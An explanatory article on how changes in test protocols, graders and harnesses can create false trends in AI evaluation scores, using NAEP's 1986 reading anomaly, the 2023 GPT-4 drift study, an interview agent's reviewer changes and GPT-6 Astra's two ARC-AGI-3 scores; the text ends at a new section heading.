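# Consistency of measurement protocols for tracking AI capability and safety over time

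## What a measurement protocol is, and how changing one can create a false trend

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to measure properties such as skill at writing software or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers, governments and independent testers publish the scores, and readers compare them over time to judge how fast AI is advancing and whether it is becoming safer. A measurement protocol is everything that determines how testers arrive at a score. It includes the test questions, the prompts, the budget of time or computation, the grader (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts), the statistical analysis, and the harness (the software that runs the model through the test and supplies any tools or memory). If testers change any of these between two dates, the score can change even when the model's ability does not, and the trend in scores will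 then be partly or wholly an artefact of the protocol change.

School testing had this problem long before AI evaluation did. In 1986, the national reading test in the United States showed a steep fall in reading ability, but most of the experts who investigated attributed the apparent fall to the test itself.

### The 1986 reading results

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the US federal government's survey of what schoolchildren know. It began in 1969 and first covered reading in 1970–71. By the late 1980s it tested a national sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 and reported group averages rather than individual scores. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a testing organisation, took over the work in 1983 and redesigned it.

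The 1986 reading averages for 9- and 17-year-olds were well below those of 1984, with the larger drop among 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds gained slightly. Edward Haertel, a Stanford education professor whose history of the programme appears in the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium*, calls the drop among 17-year-olds so drastic that it "was not credible".

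Rothman reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988) that Archie Lapointe, then NAEP's executive director, did not believe the figures either. The 13-year-olds' results and the scores in other subjects looked normal. NAEP officials asked state testing offices and the publishers of standardised tests whether they had seen a similar slump in reading, and they had not. A real fall of that size in only two years should have shown up in other results too.

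Officials looked for faults in their sampling, their statistics and the types of question on the test. They even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, might have upset some of the children. Lapointe described all of these as blind alleys. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors of sampling, scaling and quality control but reached no firm conclusion about the cause. They could not rule out the changes ETS had made to the assessment since 1984, or estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had. When the pupils and the test both change, as they did between 1984 and 1986, a difference in scores could come from either, and reanalysing the same answers cannot separate the two effects.

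*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out a new definition of age eligibility, a single testing period in the spring instead of three across the school year, and a battery of four subjects. Reading questions carried over from 1984 also appeared in different positions in the 1986 booklets, next to different questions.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes the findings of a panel of 15 experts, appointed by the Education Department and chaired by Haertel. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one, and had answered more questions about their background. The gap between weak and strong readers was much wider than before, so the majority thought the changes had hurt weak readers most. They also suspected that the 1984 average was inflated, because school reforms in 1983 might have pushed some weak 17-year-olds to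 drop out. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast. Early phonics could not by itself explain the drop among 17-year-olds, whose scores had fallen most, but nobody had the data to refute Chall.

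NAEP got those data in 1988 by giving the 1984 test to one sample of pupils and the 1986 test to another. Statisticians call this a bridge. Both samples came from the same population at the same time, so any difference between their average scores, beyond what chance would produce, had to come from the tests.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported that work, and Rothman summarised it in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Average reading proficiency had dipped slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and by 1988 it was back at its 1984 level. The large declines probably arose because the testers had asked 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The investigators did not claim to understand the results fully, and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its published trend. The reading table in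 the Digest of Education Statistics, *Percent of students at or above selected reading proficiency levels* (1999), skips from 1984 to 1988.

The bridge shrank the fall and also reversed the result for thirteen-year-olds, who had seemed to gain slightly in 1986 but, on the corrected figures, dipped slightly like the other age groups. If both accounts are right, the new protocol lowered scores at ages 9 and 17 and slightly raised them at 13, so no single correction would have fixed the whole series.

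ETS had some warning that this could happen. *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test* (Dorans and Kingston, 1982), a study from ETS's own research series, advised that if a question links an old form of a test to a new one, and its surroundings affect how people answer it, testers should keep it in the same position on both forms.

Zwick and colleagues summarized the lesson in a sentence that testing specialists still repeat: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) credits the maxim to Albert Beaton and points out that he calls exact compliance "impossible in actual practice" in the next line.

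### A fixed series beside a revised one

NAEP's solution was to run two assessments. The long-term trend series keeps its questions and procedures as stable as it can, while main NAEP follows changes in what schools teach. Haertel's history for the National Assessment Governing Board dates the split in reading to 1984, when ETS continued a smaller data collection using the old procedures. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* places the separation after the 1985–86 assessment and attributes it to the reading anomaly.

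The two assessments have since diverged. The long-term series still samples pupils by age, relies mostly on multiple-choice questions, and takes its content from objectives that NAEP drew up around 1980. Main NAEP samples by school grade, requires more written answers and problem solving, and has its content revised about once a decade. Its current trend lines go back only to 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading.

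Even the stable series had to change, because by 2004 the law required accommodations for pupils with disabilities and for those still learning English. NAEP staff also dropped "I don't know" as an answer option and stopped using the tape recordings that had paced pupils through the booklets. This time they ran the old and new procedures in parallel before switching, in 2003–04. The results were only a few points apart, so they kept the same scale.

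*NAEP Trends* (Beaton and Chromy, 2010) shows how much the choice of series matters. Beaton and Chromy put the main NAEP scores on the long-term scale by matching the starting-year averages and the spread of scores, then fitted straight lines to both series. From 1990 on, mathematics scores rose by 0.78 points a year for 9-year-olds in the long-term series and by 1.48 points a year for fourth-graders in main NAEP. The gap was statistically significant in mathematics at the elementary and middle school levels, but not in reading. Both figures may be correct, because the series differ in the mathematics they cover and the children they count. NCES, the federal statistics office responsible for the assessment, says results from the two cannot be compared directly.

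### What goes into an AI score

An AI test has at least as many moving parts. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint that audits the public record of AI progress, writes a score in a form that simplifies to

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the observed score, and θ (theta) is the ability of a given model on a given date, which may combine several abilities. The function h is a particular version of the test, which turns ability into a score. The terms after the semicolon are the test conditions, where p is the prompt or harness, r is the resources the model may use to answer, and j is the judge, or grader. Finally, ε (epsilon) is error. Costa offers the equation as an accounting identity and does not fit it to data. It lists what must stay the same, or be corrected for, before a change in Y counts as a change in θ.

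Several of these terms have close parallels in a school test. Moving a question within a booklet changes the version, and allowing more time changes the budget. But AI testers have far more ways to alter the conditions than NAEP's testers had. They can give a model a web browser, let it try a problem fifty times, or spend months improving the prompts. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and better elicitation raises scores without any change to the model.

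Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. Random error scatters results in both directions. A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, for example, or a sample of questions may happen to suit it. If single runs scatter around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 100 independent runs scatters by only half a point, because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Systematic error pushes every result the same way. If a harness adds 8 points to every run, the average of a million runs is still 8 points too high. NAEP's very large sample in 1986 kept the random error of its averages small but did not reduce the error caused by the altered booklets. A large sample can even make matters worse, because the narrow margin of error can make a wrong number look reliable.

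Whether an error is random can depend on what testers repeat. Running a model many times on the same 50 questions averages out the variation in its answers. But if those questions happen to be unusually easy for the model, its score will tend to be too high in every run, and testers can reduce that error only by using new questions.

A few more terms recur in what follows, and NAEP's history supplies an example of most of them.

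The *construct* is the property that a score is meant to reflect, such as reading ability or coding ability. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the score should estimate. NAEP's long-term series estimates an average over all 9-year-olds and main NAEP an average over all fourth-graders, so their estimands differ even when the construct is roughly the same. Two estimands can give very different numbers for the same AI model. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will, if its attempts are independent, solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. Both numbers are correct, but plotting one after the other in a single series would show an improvement that did not happen.

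*Drift* occurs when the system, the test, the grader or the test conditions change over time but keep the same name, and nobody records the change. It can affect a question even if the wording stays the same. Kolen describes a science question on acid rain that NAEP used in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over those years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science.

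*Contamination* occurs when test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test, so that recall is mistaken for ability. Human test scores can be contaminated too. Stedman notes in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (2009) that in the 1970s scores were higher on NAEP questions that the programme had already released.

*Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so near the top that a test no longer distinguishes between them. ETS had a version of this problem with its 1983–84 reading data. Many pupils had answered every question correctly, and the standard method for estimating an individual's level gives no usable estimate for a perfect score.

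An *anchor* is a model or test question that testers measure under both an old and a new protocol. *Linking* uses anchors to estimate how scores under one protocol translate into scores under the other. Anchors also need monitoring. Michaelides (2006) observes in *Effects of Misbehaving Common Items on Aggregate Scores* that shared questions can become harder or easier when teaching priorities shift, or when their format or position changes. The 1986 booklets had this weakness because the surroundings of the repeated questions meant to connect the two years had changed.

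### A worked example

Suppose that the true score of the best available model on some test rises by 5 points a year, from 50 in the first year to 65 in the fourth. From the third year on, the testers use a better harness that raises every model's score by 8 points, but they publish all the results as one series under one name. For simplicity, assume there is no random error.

| Year | True score | Published score | Straight line fitted to published scores |
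|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 60 | 68 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 73 | 73.8 |

The least-squares line through the published scores rises 8.2 points a year, while the true rate is 5. The extra 3.2 points come entirely from the change of harness. In a four-year series, a jump between the second and third years adds 40% of its size to the annual slope, so the 8-point jump adds 3.2 points. If the switch had come a year earlier or later, it would have added 30%, or 2.4 points.

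The problem isn't visible in the fit. The line comes within 2.4 points of every published score and accounts for about 96% of the variation among them, which most readers would take as a sign of a steady trend. But the line forecasts a score of 90 at about year 6, and the true score doesn't reach 90 until year 9.

An analyst who knows when the harness changed can do better by adding a step to the model, which lets the line jump once, between years 2 and 3, but keeps the same slope on both sides. Beaton and Chromy used such a term for NAEP's changes of procedure. Fitted to the published scores above, the model gives the correct slope of 5 and the correct step of 8. But the step measures the effect of the protocol only if nothing else caused the jump. If part of it had come from a real breakthrough in the same year, the four published scores would be the same, and the analyst would mistake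 that progress for a protocol effect.

Testers can separate the two explanations by using an anchor, a model they run under both harnesses. They rerun the model from year 2, which scored 55 under the old harness, and it scores 63 under the new one. Because the model is the same, the 8-point difference comes from the harness. Subtracting 8 from the later scores of 68 and 73 gives 60 and 65, and the slope returns to 5 points a year. NAEP's 1988 bridge used the same reasoning, but it compared two samples from one population of pupils instead of testing one model twice.

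With real data, the measured offset also has random error. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one run under each harness has a standard deviation of about 7, which is nearly as large as the offset. Averaging 50 runs under each harness reduces that to 1 point.

The correction also assumes that the offset is the same for every model, and more runs of the same anchor cannot test this. Suppose the new harness offers tools that stronger models use better, so that it adds 4 points to the year-2 model's score, 8 to the year-3 model's and 12 to the year-4 model's. The published series is then 50, 55, 68 and 77, with a slope of 9.4. Testers who re-run only the year-2 model will find an offset of 4 and subtract it from both later scores, which leaves a slope of 7.8, still more than 50% above the true slope of 5. They need a second anchor of different strength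 to notice the mistake. For instance, they could also run the year-4 model under the old harness, where it would score 65, showing an offset of 12. With several anchors spread over the range of ability, analysts can fit a link between the harnesses that rescales the scores as well as shifting them.

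## Tracking deployed systems that change: ChatGPT in 2023 and a commercial agent in 2026

In 2023, an unchanged test made GPT-4, one of the language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, appear to have become worse at mathematics. This result was as misleading as NAEP's false decline in reading, which came from a changed test.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March, but OpenAI denied degrading it. OpenAI let programmers query March and June copies, or snapshots, of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to both snapshots of each model and scored the answers the same way.

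"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reports a test in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told to think step by step. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly in March 2023 and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered "No".

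In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". The table shows how two models that cannot tell primes from composites (products of smaller numbers) would do on such a test.

| Model | 500 primes | 500 composites | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
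| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never answers "prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose a model is asked whether numbers are prime, but ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability g. If a share w of the numbers are prime, its expected score is wg + (1 − w)(1 − g). When every number is prime, w is 1 and the score is g. When half are prime, the score is 50% whatever g is. A test made only of primes therefore can't show whether a model has become less able to identify primes or just answers "prime" less often.

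Narayanan and Kapoor tested for this by giving the models 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. They left out any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these composites prime, while the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. When a model wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the factors to check and then gave an answer without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the updates had changed only their default guess.

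Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test. GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51% on the mixed set, according to the abstract that Price reprinted in *Journal Article* (2024), a notice on the library news site InfoDocket. If primes and composites were equally common, a model that always answered "No" would score 50%, which is close to the later result but well below the earlier one. The revised set included easy composites such as 16,450 and 9,175, which the March version correctly rejected because they are divisible by 2 or 5. The March version therefore had some skill on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded. Their "equally bad" verdict holds for hard composites, and the size of the fall depends on which composites the testers choose.

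### One model, opposite trends

The revised paper also has a test on which a habit of saying yes or no makes no difference. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the happy numbers in 500 short intervals, with and without the instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's scores were:

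| Prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Question with "think step by step" | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Even with a constant protocol, a tester who used only the plain question would have reported a small improvement, while one who used only the longer prompt would have reported a large drop. The instruction in the longer prompt added 56.6 points in March and 3.2 in June. Neither row shows whether another prompt would have restored the March score. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in slides from October 2023 that the capability was still there but needed slightly different prompts.

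They had a general reason to expect this. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, but developers regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of further training. A real loss of ability is therefore less likely but still possible, and they claimed only that the paper contained no evidence of one.

The code test had a different problem. Chen and colleagues took 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, asked for code only, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which help display it in a chat window but made it invalid as a program. With those marks removed, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. A user's re-scoring, quoted in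 *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the same result, with 26 correct programs in March and 35 in June.

GPT-4 had therefore improved at writing correct code. The 10% score was still a fair measure for a company whose software ran the model's output directly, since that software would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor described the test as checking only whether the code ran, which isn't quite right, because the judge also required correct answers. The score combined whether the code was correct with whether the model followed a formatting instruction, and GPT-4 had improved at the first and got worse at the second.

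Formatting could also produce a false gain. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside an agent, a program that let it search Wikipedia to answer questions. The score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for the later one, but in at least some cases the March version had found the right answer and given it in a format the program couldn't read.

The study still has value as a record of behaviour. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the change between versions was much larger than random variation. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

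For some safety questions, testers want to measure behaviour itself. The share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, which is a real change whether or not the model could still have answered them. But the result depended on the prompt. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a popular jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's refusals, the share fell from 78% to 31%.

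### Unannounced changes to hosted models

Chen and colleagues knew which snapshots they were testing, but most people who use a model hosted on its developer's servers rely on the developer to tell them when it changes. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but in *20th July 2023*, an entry on his link blog, he called "the lack of release notes and transparency" possibly the biggest story in the affair. OpenAI acknowledged that month that updates could make a model worse at some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

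Dated snapshots help, but OpenAI kept them available for only a few months. When testers change a protocol, the obvious way to link the new version to the old one is to rerun an old model, and they can't do that once the developer has withdrawn it.

A hosted model can also get worse without anyone intending to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced poor answers from its Claude models between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked low-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Because the faults were intermittent, anyone testing Claude in those weeks could have recorded a lower score even though the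 model's name and announced version had not changed.

### A job interviewer with changing reviewers

When people grade a deployed system, both the system and the graders can change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October 2026, Zhang and Esposito tracked both at micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent, Zara, interviews job applicants by video. Zara asks questions suited to the role, follows up on the answers and ends the call. The firm's records imply between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week.

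From March to August 2026, three reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. They scored each recording on nine aspects, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The researchers averaged the nine scores into an index, measured in standard deviations of the recordings' scores. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each later batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

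The raw index was flat, rising by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But B was much stricter than A, scoring recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. The researchers wrote each score as

y = θ + γ + ε

where θ is the agent's reliability in that batch, γ is the reviewer's severity and ε is everything else, such as an awkward interview. The average for a batch therefore includes each reviewer's severity, weighted by the share of recordings that reviewer scored. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations, compared with a batch that A had scored alone. Between 9 May and 10 August the agent improved by an estimated 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

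Zhang and Esposito separated the two effects by fitting a regression with a term for each batch and a term for each reviewer. All reviewers of a batch score the same version of the agent, so a gap between two reviewers' scores measures their relative severity, provided that neither got harder interviews. Subtracting that gap puts their scores on the same scale. Zhang and Esposito then smoothed the batch estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On the adjusted scale, the index rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month and by 0.53 over the whole period. The clearest gain was in conversation structure, where the share of interviews with a problem fell from 63% to 23%.

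As in NAEP's case, one correction would not have fixed everything. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on delays but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and was less likely to report a critical failure, such as a dropped call or badly mismatched sound and picture. The adjusted rate of these failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August, so for part of the spring, quality as measured by the index and by critical failures moved in opposite directions. Some of the failures may not have been Zara's. The firm found a fault that made a second recording overwrite the first when a candidate reconnected, and a reviewer could easily have blamed the agent for the result.

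The adjustment also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. That isn't quite true, because the gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain. The conclusion doesn't depend on that gap, since A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month. A more serious possibility is that A and B both became more lenient, which would look the same in the ratings as a better agent. Having reviewers re-score some old recordings would have checked this directly. Zhang and Esposito extend their warning to automated graders and would treat each new version as a new reviewer.

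### Changes between releases

The firm's change log lists three releases that altered Zara's behaviour in this period, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest single jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, occurred between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the April release. Zhang and Esposito could not explain it. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing the version name. The mix of applicants may also have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

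The researchers used this unexplained movement to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. In their model, the variance of the estimate grows by a fixed amount each week. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty is as large as the biggest change they saw around a release, 0.20 standard deviations. The five-week figure is rough, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. The model also treats the movement as gradual, when nearly all of the movement outside the releases came from the one jump in late May, so a firm's evaluation could be badly out of date after a week or still accurate after three months.

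Support tickets provide a check that does not involve the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which came from the same users through the same system. The absolute number of interview complaints did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled, so complaints per interview fell by about 7% a month. The estimate is sensitive to the dates. If the period ends on 31 August, the relative fall is 8% a month and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

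The tickets support the direction of the adjusted trend but can't confirm its size, because only some of the people who have a bad interview complain, and that share may have changed as the firm drew fewer applicants through referrals. The ticket record also begins too late to check the ratings from March and April. It can't show that the reviews caused the improvement either, because micro1 evaluated the agent throughout and had no unevaluated version for comparison.

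## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, one day, two scores

At micro1, both the agent and its reviewers changed over several months, but scores can also differ when no time has passed. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on the same set of puzzle games. The runs differed mainly in the harness, which determined how much of its earlier thinking Astra had available at each move.

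### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The test consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. On each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player must work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before.

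ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished "semi-private" games. It keeps another 55 for a competition and has released the remaining 25 as a demonstration. The public games are easier, so scores on the public and semi-private sets aren't comparable.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level, the score is

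S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number that the median person needed, among those who completed the level. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a different harness that used the official scoring software, gives the formula in this form. The foundation's own paper applies the square after the cap, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

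A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person to finish a level scores 25% on it. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the median person's action count, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2 and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that finishes only the first three levels, using as many actions as the human baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions on each level, it scores 7%. The final result is the average over all the games.

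A typical person would score well below 100%, since many testers never finished the games they tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two conditions. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning (the working it does before it replies) from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

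OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most the last 42 grids would fit. A person needs about 50 actions to complete level 6 of one public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model reached the end.

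In these games, a player learns from early moves what the later ones will do, so a model that has lost its reasoning has to work out the game again before each action. The loss would hardly matter in a quiz with unrelated questions. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, the model thought less before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells the service it was recommending. It published a score only for the two settings together, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

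ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show a larger effect. Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does, and ARC Prize tested six levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
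| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The two headline scores are the best in each column, and they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Across effort levels, scores span 45 points on the Standard harness but only 3 on the Provider Adapter, where the differences may be noise, since the highest setting did not give the best score. The average of the six Provider Adapter scores is 98.3%, which is perhaps a fairer summary than the headline 99.9%.

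### Comparing companies or measuring what users can get

The argument for the Standard harness is that it is the same for every model. If each company supplied its own, a difference between two models' scores could come from their harnesses. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, given that the harness supplies all the information a player needs.

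ARC Prize had evidence that harnesses could make scores misleading. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the gain probably came from the designers' own insight into some kinds of puzzle. The foundation therefore announced in March that its official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no special software beyond a plain prompt.

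The Provider Adapter is a different kind of help because it contains no strategies for the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, drew this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all of a developer's customers. He conceded that letting companies use different settings created "a potential parity issue", but he thought this was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

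The higher score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes how OpenAI presented the result, but notes that any developer can use the adapter's features. Those features also made the runs cheaper. People who took the test could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which ARC Prize set the human baseline.

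The same interface may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and models that rely less on it would lose fewer points on the Standard harness. Comparing the 62.7% with another company's score is therefore a fair test of how the models perform through that interface, but it may be a poor guide to how they would compare in their own products. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

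### The trend since March

The earliest scores in the series had already changed once. At launch in March, The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. On 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the human baseline changed from the second-best player on each level to the median player, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%. Some of the games changed in the same update. In the revised table, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, and Gemini has 0.40%.

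ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline gave too much weight to luck, because one unlucky early choice could put the best path out of reach. It puts the effect of the new rules at about half a percentage point. That difference is trivial for a model scoring 60%, but the leading score in March was only about half a percent, and the order of the top two models changed.

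By July the best score was 30.16%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The next data point is Astra's, 41 days later, and the size of the rise depends on which of Astra's two scores the analyst uses.

| Measure | Astra at 62.7% | Astra at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise since Opus 5 | 32.5 points | 69.7 points |
| Rise per week | 5.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Distance left to 100% | 37.3 points | 0.1 points |

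Progress sped up on either score, since the previous rise of about 30 points had taken some four months. But if an analyst puts 99.9% after 30.16% in one series, 37.2 points of the 69.7-point rise come from the choice of harness and setting. Whether the test is saturated also depends on which score is used. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article published after Sol's 7.8% result, observed that a line through the scores would reach saturation by the end of the year. The higher score had already reached it by September, while the lower score left the best model with more than a third of the way to go.

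The discrepancy grows if the analyst fits an S-shaped curve, a common choice for scores that can't exceed 100%. Converting each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), turns such a curve into a straight line. From Opus 5 to Astra, the log-odds rise by 1.4 on the Standard harness and by 7.7 with the 99.9% score, which makes the trend more than five times as steep. Replacing 99.9% with the 98.6% that Astra scored in another run on the same harness, at maximum effort, reduces the rise to 5.1, because small differences in score near 100% have a large effect on the log-odds.

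The mixed comparison still spread widely. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many outlets compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW did too, but later corrected the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%. The Decoder's July headline has a similar fault, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

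At maximum effort, the provider's features added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 36 points to Astra's on the semi-private games. Linking the two series would therefore require testing several anchor models, including Opus 5, on the same games.

The Standard series is more consistent, though not perfectly. The July results led to a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, the gap between Sol and Opus 5 is partly due to a difference in access. Companies may also have trained later models on games of this type, now that the format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites a private benchmark of interactive puzzles called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The smaller improvement is consistent with training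 on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it, and keeping the harness constant can't rule it out.

### Smaller choices, from the prompt to the server

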